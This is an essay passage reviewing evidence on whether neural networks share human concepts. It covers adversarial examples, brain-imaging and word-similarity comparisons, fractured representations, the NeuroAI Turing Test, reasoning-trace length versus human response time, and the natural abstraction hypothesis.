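Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, propose an explanation for adversarial examples. People learn to recognise a cat from a stream of views as the cat, the light and their own eyes move, whereas a classifier usually learns from labelled still images. Developers assume that these images convey the human way of classifying, but a classifier that agrees with people on new photographs may still classify slightly differently, and someone who looks for the differences can find them. Ordinary test sets measure agreement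 in most cases. Checking agreement in all cases, including the hard ones that someone may have a motive to find, requires an active search for disagreement.

The mismatch can be limited to part of a network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when a slightly altered picture of a dog made a classifier answer "car", the middle layers still mostly represented it as a dog. At least for adversarial examples, this supports the defence that a network may have the concept but mishandle it at a later step.

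An fMRI experiment found a similar split between a network's internals and its output. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2021) used 40 photographs, each with two counterparts. One was the same photograph with faint noise added, which AlexNet misclassified although people still recognised the picture. The other looked like meaningless noise to people, but AlexNet gave it the photograph's label with over 99% confidence. Activity patterns in people's early visual areas matched what they perceived. The patterns for the faintly altered photographs resembled those for the originals, while the patterns for the noise images did not. In AlexNet, no layer before the output grouped the images as its labels did.

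Encoding models fitted to the brain's responses to ordinary photographs also predicted its responses to the faintly altered photographs, but not to the noise images. So an encoding model that works on natural images can fail on other images that the network puts in the same category.

The brain result is less surprising than the network result, because the altered photographs have nearly the same pixels as the originals, so early visual areas would respond to them similarly whatever the person perceived. The study also had only three volunteers, including the paper's first author, and AlexNet dates from 2012.

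### Perturbations that also move people

Adversarial examples have some effect on people. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) described an experiment in which people saw two pictures, neither of a cat, and chose which looked more like one. Small changes made vision models classify one picture as a cat and the other as a truck. People chose the "cat" picture slightly more often than chance. The bias was about 2 to 3% for changes as small as those he showed the audience, and it grew with larger changes.

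This counts against the view that such changes consist entirely of patterns that mean nothing to human vision, because some of what pushes a network towards "cat" also pushes people that way. But the effect on people is much smaller. The volunteers had to pick one of two pictures, which can reveal a leaning too weak to notice, while a network changes its answer outright. The changes were also designed to work on a group of models, so they probably relied less on the quirks of any one. People and networks may therefore share some of the features that matter for recognising a cat but give them very different weights.

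Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to bring the weights closer together with a classifier modelled loosely on the eye. Human eyes constantly make tiny movements and see sharply only at the centre of the visual field, so the classifier receives several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with small random shifts and changes in contrast and colour. It also combines the guesses of several layers, so that no single layer can decide the answer. When the researchers changed an image until the classifier gave it a different label, the changes tended to look like the new category to people. Changing a picture's label to "apple", for instance, would tend to require adding something that looks like an apple.

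They interpreted these sensible-looking errors as a sign of better representations, and proposed that a model whose errors typically make sense to people will also be robust. That proposal did not hold up well. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) evaluated the classifier more strictly in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* and found that it was right on only 11% and 14% of altered images from two standard datasets, compared with 62% and 48% in the original test.

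The classifier therefore makes some errors that look human and many that do not. Errors that make sense to people are evidence that a network has picked up features people use, but the network may also use features that people ignore.

### Word meanings inside a model and in its answers

Language models can also match people on one test but not another, even when both tests ask the same question. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) used 2,539 sets of three words. At least 17 people judged each set, choosing which of two words was closer in meaning to the third, and the majority choice counted as the human answer. Individuals agreed with the majority 82% of the time.

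The researchers obtained each model's answer in two ways. They recorded the model's vectors for the three words and chose whichever of the first two had a vector closer in direction to the third, and they also asked the model the question in a prompt. The table shows the share of human answers that each method matched for seven models trained to follow instructions. The first column gives the score from the best layer.

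| Model | Read from the model's vectors | Stated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The number in each name is roughly how many billions of parameters the model has. The vectors matched people about as well in the smallest models as in the largest. The stated answers were no better than guessing in the smallest models and caught up with the vectors only at seven billion parameters or more. Answers in the wrong format don't explain this, since they made up at most 7% of these models' replies. Choosing the best layer probably inflates the scores in the first column, but only by a few percentage points because there are so many word sets.

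One interpretation is that the small models have the human relations between words but can't use them to answer a question. That would be roughly the reverse of Potemkin understanding, in which a model states a concept correctly and then misapplies it. But the researchers, not the models, compare the two vectors, so the first column measures what someone can extract from a model, which may be more than the model can use. A small model does well on similarity structure but fails when asked about ordinary words.

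The vectors also don't match people's judgments in every respect. The relative closeness of the two words in a model's space was only weakly related to how much people agreed on the answer. When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", most people chose "meow", while every model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions favoured "rat". Neither answer is wrong, because the question doesn't specify the kind of closeness. People seem to have relied on association, and the models on the fact that cats and rats are both animals.

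### Removing the match with the brain

Researchers can also change how well a model matches the brain and see what else changes. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, did this with BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model, using fMRI recordings of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio show. They fine-tuned each model on two objectives at once:

total loss = 0.1 × (word-prediction loss) + 10 × (brain loss)

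For the brain loss, they attached a small component that learned to predict the fMRI recordings from the model's activity. They reversed the training signal as it passed from this component into the model, so the component was still trained to predict the recordings while the model changed in ways that made the prediction harder. The word-prediction loss preserved the model's language ability.

This procedure could damage a model for reasons unrelated to brains, so the researchers also trained control copies the same way, but with the brain scans shuffled so they no longer matched the text. They compared a copy trained on the unshuffled scans with a control only when the first predicted brain activity significantly worse and the two predicted words about equally well.

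The copies that had lost their match with the brain did worse overall on more than 200 linguistic tasks covering grammar, word meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. The clearest losses were in grammar and meaning, although the averages for individual areas were not statistically significant. The exception was GPT-2, whose result fell just short of significance for the Harry Potter recordings (P = 0.055) and was inconsistent for the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the match with the brain.

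The researchers also did the reverse, training copies of the models to predict the brain better. These copies beat the control copies in every setting but did not always beat the original models, so training on brain recordings is not a reliable way to improve a model.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but their experiment supports a weaker claim, that some of the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for linguistic tasks. Their control used shuffled scans, which give the training nothing consistent to remove, so it accounts for the disturbance of fine-tuning but not for the loss of real information. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of information unrelated to the brain. The tasks also measure what a separate classifier can learn from a model's activity. The researchers compared word prediction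 only on unseen parts of the same chapter and stories, so the models may have become worse at predicting other text.

Still, this is one of the few cases in which a brain score is related to another measure. Vision networks' brain scores did not reliably predict how people would see the networks' metamers. In this case, copies that predicted words equally well differed in both their brain scores and their linguistic information.

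### The same outputs from different internals

Conversely, two systems can give the same answers from different representations, as the two exclusive-or networks did. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more visual example, in which two networks produce the same picture of a skull.

Each network stores one picture. It takes a pixel's position and returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every position draws the whole picture. The researchers could therefore check every possible input, which is impossible for a language model. They could also draw each neuron's responses across all positions as a picture, and see how the skull takes shape from layer to layer.

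The first skull network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from small random variations. The second had the same layout of neurons but started with random weights and learned by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture. The two pictures look identical.

In the first network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons handle the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the second, the layers contain a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two halves match only at the output. Changing a single weight in the first network opened the skull's mouth or made one eye wink, while changing a single weight in the second distorted the picture incoherently.

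Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They hypothesise that ordinary training often produces such representations, including in large language models, even when performance is excellent. They also checked whether the second network was well organised along directions that don't line up with single neurons, but it still looked disordered along the ones they examined.

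The skull networks are a problem for any criterion of shared concepts based only on verdicts. They agree on every possible case, so no set of hard cases could separate them. But small adjustments would change them in different ways. Someone who understands faces can imagine this one winking, and a small adjustment to the first network produces that picture. Whether this is a difference in concepts depends on whether having a concept includes being able to extend it.

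The evidence that large models have the same problem is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but answered 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as a sign that it used different mechanisms for the same sum. This is only one pair of questions put to an old model, and they accept that such signs can fade as models grow. They argue that the internal fracture could remain after the errors disappear, as it does in the second skull network. That is possible, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires looking inside large models.

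The skull networks are also unusual because they are tiny and each learns a single picture, a setting the researchers call a toy domain. The well-organised ones came from a search guided by people, who tended to keep networks whose variations made sense to them. In the analogy, the Picbreeder network stands for a human brain, but nobody has shown that brains store a concept in one tidy piece. Large models may also be better organised because they learn many tasks, and learning many tasks made the representations in Park's city experiment more orderly.

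Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the organisation makes a practical difference. In the simplest case, they compared two networks that computed y = |x|. They built one by hand so that a single weight set the slope on both sides of zero, and trained the other from scratch. They then repeatedly retrained both to a slightly different slope and back again, using only positive values of x. The network trained from scratch got progressively worse on negative values, while the hand-built one largely kept its accuracy. The Picbreeder networks had the same advantage over copies trained by gradient descent when retrained on part of a picture.

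Training a new network to imitate the internal activity of a well-organised one also reduced forgetting, so the hand-building or the human-guided search is less likely to explain the benefit. But the networks and tasks were again very small, and the researchers chose changes that suited the organised networks, such as a new slope that applied to both sides. When the new slope was too far from the old one, retraining broke the hand-built network's symmetry too.

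## Which evidence should count for more

The two skull networks had matching outputs but different internals, while the vision networks in the metamer experiments had good brain scores but made non-human errors. In such cases, whether we conclude that a model shares a human concept depends on which evidence we count for more. How much a match or a failure should count depends on how likely it would be in a system without the concept. Neither internals nor failures should therefore always come first, although some researchers prioritize internals and others failures.

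### The case for internal similarity

One argument for giving internal activity more weight is that if a concept is something inside a thinker that explains what the thinker does, internal activity is more direct evidence of it than answers are, because different processes can produce the same answers. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026) compared people with several language models on decisions where they could look for information before choosing. The models often came closer to people in how much they earned than in how they searched for and used information, so earnings alone made them look more human than they were.

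This is a reason to look beyond answers, but not necessarily at activation vectors. The researchers found the differences in process by observing behaviour, including how strongly the models reacted to changes in the task. A similarity score is also indirect evidence, since someone still has to show that the system uses its representations the way a person uses the concept.

Defenders of internals also point out that errors can arise before or after the concept comes into play. A vision network usually receives a photograph shrunk to a few hundred pixels across, so it may miss a small dog in the corner for the same reason a short-sighted person would. A language model may favour an answer because its wording is common, whatever the question was. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) corrected for each model's prior leaning towards particular answers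 when measuring its confidence. An error that comes from such a leaning is weak evidence about the model's grasp of the question.

Any error can be blamed on the input or output step, so defending the claim that a model has a concept in this way requires evidence in each case. The defence also assumes that the step from the model's internal representations to its answer is not part of having the concept, which is doubtful if the model fails at every use of it.

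Another complaint is that critics pick out failures when models mostly agree with people. If a model shares a concept but makes an odd error on one input in a hundred, a researcher who tries a hundred inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one error, and a paper that reports only that error gives a poor picture of the model. This criticism is fair for collections of amusing mistakes but not for the metamer experiments, which did not select photographs on which the networks would fail.

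Researchers also select for agreement, for example when they report the best-matching layer out of 48. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition* (2026) repeats the complaint that peer review encourages researchers to design studies that highlight similarities between networks and people and play down differences.

Finally, many failures shrink as models grow. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, wrote that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's successes". A failure that goes away with more training and parameters looks like a lack of capacity or knowledge, like the one behind the child's mistake about the raccoon dog. But *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) reports that large and accurate vision networks rely increasingly on strategies unlike those of people.

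A larger network makes fewer mistakes on an ordinary test, but it may avoid them by using cues that no person would use. If a new model no longer fails where an old one did, that doesn't show that the old model had the concept. Developers can also train on published failures, which may correct those examples without fixing the cause.

### The case for failures

The main argument for giving failures more weight is that natural stimuli can't distinguish systems that differ only on other stimuli. Bowers and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* about the standard image sets researchers use to compare networks with behaviour and brains. A network may predict the data well, but the comparison doesn't test which of its features make the predictions accurate.

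*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition* describes a network that seemed to classify objects as well as people did until researchers kept an object's parts but changed their relation, so that the part that had been above was now below. People changed their answer, but the network did not. It had apparently learned which parts were present, which was enough to classify the training images correctly, and ignored how they were arranged. A severe test is one that would probably expose a flaw if there were one, and accuracy on the original images was not a severe test of whether the network used relations.

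Two people can share the concept of a dog and still disagree about a wolf–dog hybrid, so a difference between a model and people may matter less when the case is remote from ordinary life. Rearranged objects are not so remote, because the relations between parts distinguish everyday objects. For example, a cylinder with a handle on its side is a mug, while one with a handle over the top is a bucket. Static that a network labels "bear" is more remote, because no camera would produce that image by accident.

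Failures also have a logical advantage. If two concepts are identical, they have the same members, so one stable disagreement about a member refutes identity, while no number of agreements could prove it. But the refutation takes more premises than it seems to. The prediction that a person and a model will give the same verdict follows only if

same concept + same information from the input + an answer step that works

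A failure shows that at least one of these three is false, but not which one. Identity may also be too strong a requirement, as the example of the vet and the six-year-old shows.

The other half of the argument is that correlations are easy to obtain. In Jia's re-analysis of brain recordings, the model's activity improved on a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but none of these results survived all the tougher controls. In the test that compared patterns of scores across brain areas, 1,224 of 2,304 comparisons were positive before any control, about what unrelated patterns would give.

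A negative result needs a severe test too, because failing to find a match is uninformative if the test could never find one. Jia therefore planted an artificial signal in simulated data, and the procedure detected it. On Brain Treebank, one of the three datasets, brain activity from one recording session also passed the test of patterns when substituted for the model. The models' failure is therefore more informative there than on the radio-story recordings, where real brain activity did not pass.

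Some matches are harder to get by accident, such as those in brain areas that respond consistently to a concept in several formats. But most high scores have other possible explanations. In the recordings that Hadidi and colleagues re-analysed, high scores could come from samples being close together in time. In Avitan and Golan's simulations, flexible fitting often favoured the wrong network. Failures can have other explanations too, so the result with fewer of them should count for more, whether it is a match or a failure.

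### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Write the odds that a model shares a concept as the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the concept is shared divided by its probability if it isn't:

odds after = odds before × ratio for the match × ratio for the failure

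All the probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Probability if the model shares the concept | Probability if it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good match of internals on natural stimuli | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 |
| Systematic failure with no peripheral cause | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Systematic failure with a peripheral cause | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

A match with brain representations is likely whether or not a model shares the human concept, because a model that tracks fur or grass instead would also produce it. Failures with a peripheral cause, meaning one in the input coding or in the step from the model's internal representations to its answer, are nearly as common in models that share the concept as in those that don't.

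If the odds that the model has the concept start at 1 to 1, the match alone raises them to 1.29, a probability of about 56%. A failure with no peripheral cause then lowers the odds to 1.29 × 0.17, or about 0.21, a probability of about 18%. A failure with a peripheral cause lowers them only to 1.29 × 0.83, or about 1.07, a probability of about 52%. The same match and the same wrong answers can therefore make it unlikely that the model has the concept or leave the odds close to even, depending on the cause of the failure.

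Often nobody knows what caused the failure. If the evidence so far makes a peripheral cause as likely as not, the probability of sharing is the average of the two results, about 35%. Learning the cause would move it to 52% if the failure is peripheral and 18% if it isn't. Another match of the same kind would move it much less.

It would take eight matches with a ratio of 1.29 each to outweigh the failure and bring the probability back above one half, and they would have to be independent. Eight brain scores on everyday photographs are not, because a network that relies on backgrounds could score well on all eight for the same reason. A better match is stronger evidence than a larger number of weak ones like these. Suppose the researchers had matched internals on pictures made to separate shape from background, where a model without the concept would do well only 20% of the time. The ratio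 would be 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the probability would be 43% with the damaging failure and 79% with the peripheral one.

Starting confidence also matters. After the weak match and the damaging failure, someone who began 80% confident would be at 46% and still think the question nearly open, while someone who began at 50% would have mostly made up their mind.

No one has measured the probabilities in this calculation. It also treats sharing a concept as all or nothing, so "doesn't share the concept" covers a grass detector, a system with half the concept and a system with a different but sensible one, each of which would produce matches and failures at its own rate. Despite these problems, the rank of a piece of evidence still comes from its ratio, and the ratio for a failure can still change several-fold with its cause.

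### Locating a failure

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, also point out that behaviour alone can't show whether a failure comes from a system's representation or from the step that turns it into an answer. In a brain, researchers have few ways to separate the two, but in a network they can read every activation and change it while the calculation is running. Suppose a network calls a dog in an unusual pose a "sofa". A researcher could proceed like this:

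1. Present the same case in another form, such as a larger picture. If the failure disappears, it probably came from the input coding. For a language model, the equivalent is to reword the question or to change the answer format.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell dogs from other things using one layer's activity on ordinary pictures, and apply it to the failing picture. If it answers "dog", the information has reached that layer.
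3. Change the activity. The classifier supplies a direction in the layer's space along which dogs differ from other things. Set the failing picture's value on that direction to one typical of dogs, leave everything else alone, and let the network finish.
4. Repeat this at every layer to find where the value first goes wrong.

If correcting the value changes the network's answer from "sofa" to "dog", the later steps can use the information, and the fault lies in how the network represented the picture. If the value was already right and the network still answered "sofa", the fault lies in the later steps. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that middle layers still represented an altered picture of a dog as a dog even though the network answered "car", which is partial evidence of a fault in the later steps.

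Changing the activity is the important step, because a classifier can extract information that the network never uses. This may have happened with the small language models tested on word meanings. Interventions can also mislead. If the network doesn't rely on the chosen direction, changing it will have no effect, wherever the fault is. An edited state may also be unlike any that a real input produces, so the network's response to it may not show how it normally works.

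Metamers make it easier to tell where a model fails. A metamer matches its photograph at a given layer, so the failure can't be blamed on a later step. Even if an earlier layer distinguishes the two images, that doesn't show it has the concept, because the pixels also contain everything needed to tell a bear from static, and nobody thinks a list of pixels has the concept.

Another kind of intervention permanently changes a model's representations and tests whether it then fails less often. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) retrained vision models to represent similarities between images more as people do. Given three pictures from broadly different categories, the original models chose the same odd one out as most people 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained models did so 66% to 69% of the time. Individual people agreed with one another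 about 62% of the time. The retrained models also did better on unfamiliar images.

This suggests that some of the original models' errors came from their representations. But retraining can change many things at once, so the cause remains uncertain. A fair control would alter the representations by the same amount in a direction unrelated to human judgements, to test whether this helps less.

A failure that affects several uses of a concept is also stronger evidence that the model lacks it. A person who has had a stroke may say "table" on seeing a dog but still reach for the lead and draw a tail, and we would say that he has lost the word but kept the concept. GPT-4o's bad rhyme is a partly similar case, because the model could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise its mistake but could not avoid it while writing. If a model got dogs wrong in labelling, description and inference, a peripheral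 cause would be much less likely.

### Controlled experiments against prediction scores

Bowers and colleagues argued that vision scientists should stop competing over which network best predicts a set of recordings and build models that explain the results of controlled experiments, in which the experimenter changes one thing to test a hypothesis about how vision works. They later denied that this meant giving up on neural networks. They objected to a field that emphasises success on observational benchmarks and downplays failures.

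Their critics mostly accepted that prediction is not enough. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended prediction as a necessary requirement and a good place to start. They also argued that networks let researchers study human representations as a whole while still considering individual psychological effects. Wichmann and colleagues want a model to explain, to predict and to work on actual images, without sacrificing any of these aims for another.

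In terms of the worked example, Bowers and colleagues recommend evidence with better ratios, and for the narrow question of shared concepts they seem right. This doesn't mean putting behaviour before internals, because internal similarity can be tested with controls, as in the fMRI experiment with AlexNet's noise images, and behaviour can be tested without them, as on a leaderboard of accuracy scores. Unlike a designed experiment, prediction over many natural stimuli can also reveal differences that nobody had thought to test for, such as GPT-2 XL's poor predictions for social and emotional passages.

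Researchers have argued over how these principles apply to Brain-Score, the benchmark for vision networks. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Malhotra and Bowers, who altered the images and found that backgrounds drove the networks' predictions of neural activity more than the objects did. Feather, Khosla and colleagues reply that the brain area responds to more than an object's category, so a network that predicts its response to backgrounds may be getting the biology right. If the neurons respond to backgrounds, the score fairly measures how well the network predicts their activity. But a score that comes largely from backgrounds is poor evidence that the network and the monkey recognise the object in the same way.

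Centaur, a version of the language model Llama trained further on data from psychology experiments, raises a similar problem for behaviour. According to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), a regression based on how evenly Centaur spread probability across the possible answers explained 87% of the variance in people's response times. The same regression explained 75% when based on unmodified Llama and 77% when based on conventional cognitive models, so Centaur's further training accounts for only a small part of the 87%. Vankov and colleagues point to a test in which Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly, where most people manage about seven. A failure counts only against the claim it tests, so this is strong evidence that Centaur does not remember as people do, but it has little bearing on whether the model shares, say, the concept of a digit.

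### Requiring a match in both

The NeuroAI Turing Test, proposed by Jenelle Feather, Khosla and colleagues, would end the dispute over which evidence counts for more by requiring models to match humans in both behavior and internal representations. Alan Turing's original test considered only whether a machine's conversation could pass for a person's. Under the new test, a model's representations could differ from a person's only as much as people's brains differ from one another. Feather also led the metamer experiments.

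To run the test, a researcher picks a measure M, such as RSA, and calculates two sets of distances:

Δ_organism = {M(X_i, X_j)} for every pair of different people or animals i and j

Δ_model = {M(X_m, X_i)} for the model m and every person or animal i

X stands for the recorded responses to the same stimuli, which can be neural activity or behaviour. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the model-to-brain distances and the brain-to-brain distances, and the model-to-brain distances are not systematically larger.

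By this standard, some models already do well on some brain areas. Feather, Khosla and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the agreement between animals on common recordings from the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, and come close in the part of the rodent brain that tracks location. Models fall clearly short in hearing, in language and in tasks that require predicting what physical objects will do next. The researchers conclude that the datasets on which models do well have become too easy and that the field needs new ones.

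How easy the test is to pass depends heavily on the data. With only three animals and a measure that is the same in both directions, there are three distances in each set. Six numbers can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided probability of 2/20, or 0.1, in a standard rank test. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test could not distinguish any model from a monkey, however poor the model, and the result would depend entirely on the second condition, for which the researcher chooses the statistic. Noisy recordings also make the test easier to pass, because they make brains look less alike than they are. Feather, Khosla and colleagues accept that limited data can make the test too lenient and recommend checking whether agreement between animals still rises as researchers record more neurons or show more stimuli.

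The test is also too strict in one way for the question of shared concepts. On their account, a system with superhuman abilities fails on behaviour because anyone could tell it from a person. A model might fail just for knowing every breed of dog, although a vet who knew as much would still have the concept of a dog. They allow a narrower test of a single brain area, where behaviour need not match, but that test no longer requires both kinds of match.

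Each choice of M defines its own NeuroAI Turing Test, and a model can pass one and fail another, so we still have to decide which measures should count for more. If M compares responses to everyday photographs, a grass detector could pass. Requiring both kinds of match is safer than requiring one, but the requirement is only as demanding as the stimuli used in the tests.

### Reasoning length and response time

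A dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* shows how hard it is to apply any of this to a real case. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, 2025) found that the length of the trace predicts how long people take to solve the same problem. The published version covered seven kinds of problem. The correlation between trace length and people's solving time averaged 0.57 within each kind, and the correlation between the averages for each kind was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and puzzles with coloured grids took the most.

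MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (2025) reports that the researchers saw this as one way the models think like people, but said they did not yet know whether models and brains use similar representations. First author Andrea Gregor de Varda noted that reasoning traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right.

Vankov and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning trace by running the open model gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks at five settings for reasoning effort, one of which removed the trace altogether. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, although people were slower on the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues argue that if the length of the trace reflected the work needed to solve a problem, shortening or removing it should have lowered accuracy. They suggest that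 models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions and now reproduce that pattern.

Two other letters challenged the inference. Dujmović compared birds and cars to argue that two systems can behave in correlated ways without sharing a mechanism. Hu argued that the trace may be a performance that helps the model produce its next words without reflecting the underlying computation. In their replies, de Varda and colleagues defended the match at what they call the rational level, which concerns how much effort a problem deserves rather than the steps a system takes to solve it. They also argued that a trace can measure effort even if it doesn't reflect the underlying computation.

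In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) looked for a middle position by giving two sizes of the same open model six tasks at three levels of effort. Trace length correlated with human response time at every level (0.24 to 0.91), and the average correlation was nearly identical across levels. They conclude that training fixes how a model spreads its effort over problems and that the effort setting only limits the total.

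That stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces, and hardly at all on arithmetic. Hu and Wang say that a stable result means little if the manipulation fails. They reasonably treat the small effect as a finding about the models, but it can't also show that the match with people withstands interference. Their statistical tests for a difference between effort levels were also inconclusive.

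Their finer comparisons are more useful. They checked whether models wrote more for harder sums, such as those with an extra number or with carrying, and found this in 47 of 48 cases. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. A model that wrote more on every hard-looking task would be less likely to reproduce this. However, a significant result for digits and a non-significant one for words don't establish that the two effects differ, and any system that adds column by column would take longer over a carry.

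Another result counts against the explanation that models merely copy longer solutions. Hu and Wang describe earlier work in which models trained to imitate a reasoning model's traces kept the long form, but their match with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If imitation were enough to produce the match, the imitating models should have kept more of it, unless they were just worse models.

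The match in effort is real, but it is very weak evidence that the model reasons as people do. Harder problems usually need more steps, so almost any system that works step by step would produce a correlation with human time. Vankov and colleagues' removal of the trace is stronger evidence, since a person forced to answer a hard problem instantly would probably fail and the model mostly didn't. But most of the six tasks may have been too easy for the model to need its trace. To rule that out, researchers would have to use problems that the model can't solve without reasoning, limit people's time and the model's trace by comparable amounts, and compare which problems each starts to get wrong.

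## What the answer implies about shared human values

Models trained on human text and pictures agree with people on most ordinary cases, and some researchers hope this agreement will extend to moral concepts. Whether it would last in unfamiliar situations depends partly on its source. If it comes from the structure of the world, it should survive changes in how developers design and train models, but it may not if it comes from shared data and similar training.

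### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), set out the more optimistic view in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He divides it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
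- Convergence: a wide variety of learners arrive at roughly the same summaries.

Abstractability has a simple formal version. Let X be every detail of a system, Y something far away from it, and f(X) a summary with far fewer numbers. The summary is good enough if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

so that someone who knows the summary learns nothing more about Y from the remaining details. Wentworth's example is a box of bouncing balls. Collisions amplify any small uncertainty about where each ball is and how fast it moves, and soon only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box are of any use for prediction. Similarly, an engineer can predict a gearbox from the angle of each gear and ignore its atoms.

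Wentworth proposed a test for each claim. First, researchers would simulate a realistic system in detail and check whether only a few variables carry the information that reaches its distant parts. Second, they would check whether people recognise those variables as familiar concepts. Third, they would train various learners in a simulated world whose best summary they already know and look for that summary inside the learners.

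The convergence findings are mainly relevant to the third claim. Park's city experiment comes closest to Wentworth's test, because two coordinates summarise each city and networks trained on different tasks developed similar maps. But those networks all had the same architecture, and Wentworth's claim covers a wide variety of learners. Comparisons with brains and human judgements are only partial evidence about human-compatibility, because a model could match people on a concept that isn't the kind of summary Wentworth describes. None of these experiments tests abstractability, because none calculates which information about a real dog reaches things far away from it.

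The hypothesis also doesn't establish that AI models share human values. People care about trees, cars and other people, and Wentworth expects many learners to share these concepts, which he calls the inputs to human values. That doesn't imply that goodness is a summary of the same kind. He is also unsure of the hypothesis itself. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he gives a probability of about 10–20% that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an AI's concepts to be alien, is basically right where they disagree. Yudkowsky has accepted that an AI may have recognisable thoughts about electrons, but he expects much larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own make-up, such as "easy to understand", because ease and effort are not features of the environment.

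### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, proposed a weaker claim in a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Under his *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, learners arrive at the same concepts when they learn from similar data under similar pressures, and the match may break when these change. He compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) have similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. But that shape also depended on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look quite different.

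Kulveit thinks nearly all learners share the need to compress information. Describing an apple atom by atom would take about 10²⁵ numbers, while a learner that treats it as one object needs only a handful, such as its position and momentum. He therefore expects that even aliens would share our concepts of objects and arithmetic, and that aliens who learned from human data would also have concepts of chairs, money and promises.

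An adversarial example can make a classifier answer "toaster" where people still see an apple. The network's concept of an apple also diverges from the human one when an algorithm adjusts a picture to get the highest possible "apple" score from the network. Kulveit thinks the two concepts agree on natural images but diverge under optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores highest. He suggests that a human-like concept of an apple depends on the architecture, and cites the multi-resolution classifier as evidence. That classifier did much worse under stricter tests, so it is weak evidence for his point about architecture, but the metamer experiments are independent evidence that the concepts diverge.

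If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, similar learners will also converge, so most evidence of convergence fits both it and Kulveit's hypothesis, with a likelihood ratio close to 1 in the terms of the earlier worked example. Telling the two apart requires evidence from changing the learners. So far, broad categories have mostly survived such changes, but their exact boundaries have not. For instance, ordinary vision networks mostly failed to recognise one another's metamers. This fits Kulveit's hypothesis somewhat better, at least for the boundaries.

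Several commenters on the post doubted that the two hypotheses were distinct. One wrote that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal. Another pointed out that wings evolved repeatedly because physical laws limit the ways of flying, so the repeated evolution and the laws are aspects of one phenomenon. This objection is good for concepts produced by universal pressures alone, but weaker for cues such as the watermarks in internet photographs, which only some learners are under pressure to use. The two hypotheses therefore differ on how many concepts depend on special pressures, and which ones.

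A further exchange concerned what makes a grouping natural. Colours that lie close together when described by their red, green and blue values can lie far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. One commenter concluded that natural groups require a natural space. Another replied that research on natural abstractions relies on information, which does not depend on the coordinates:

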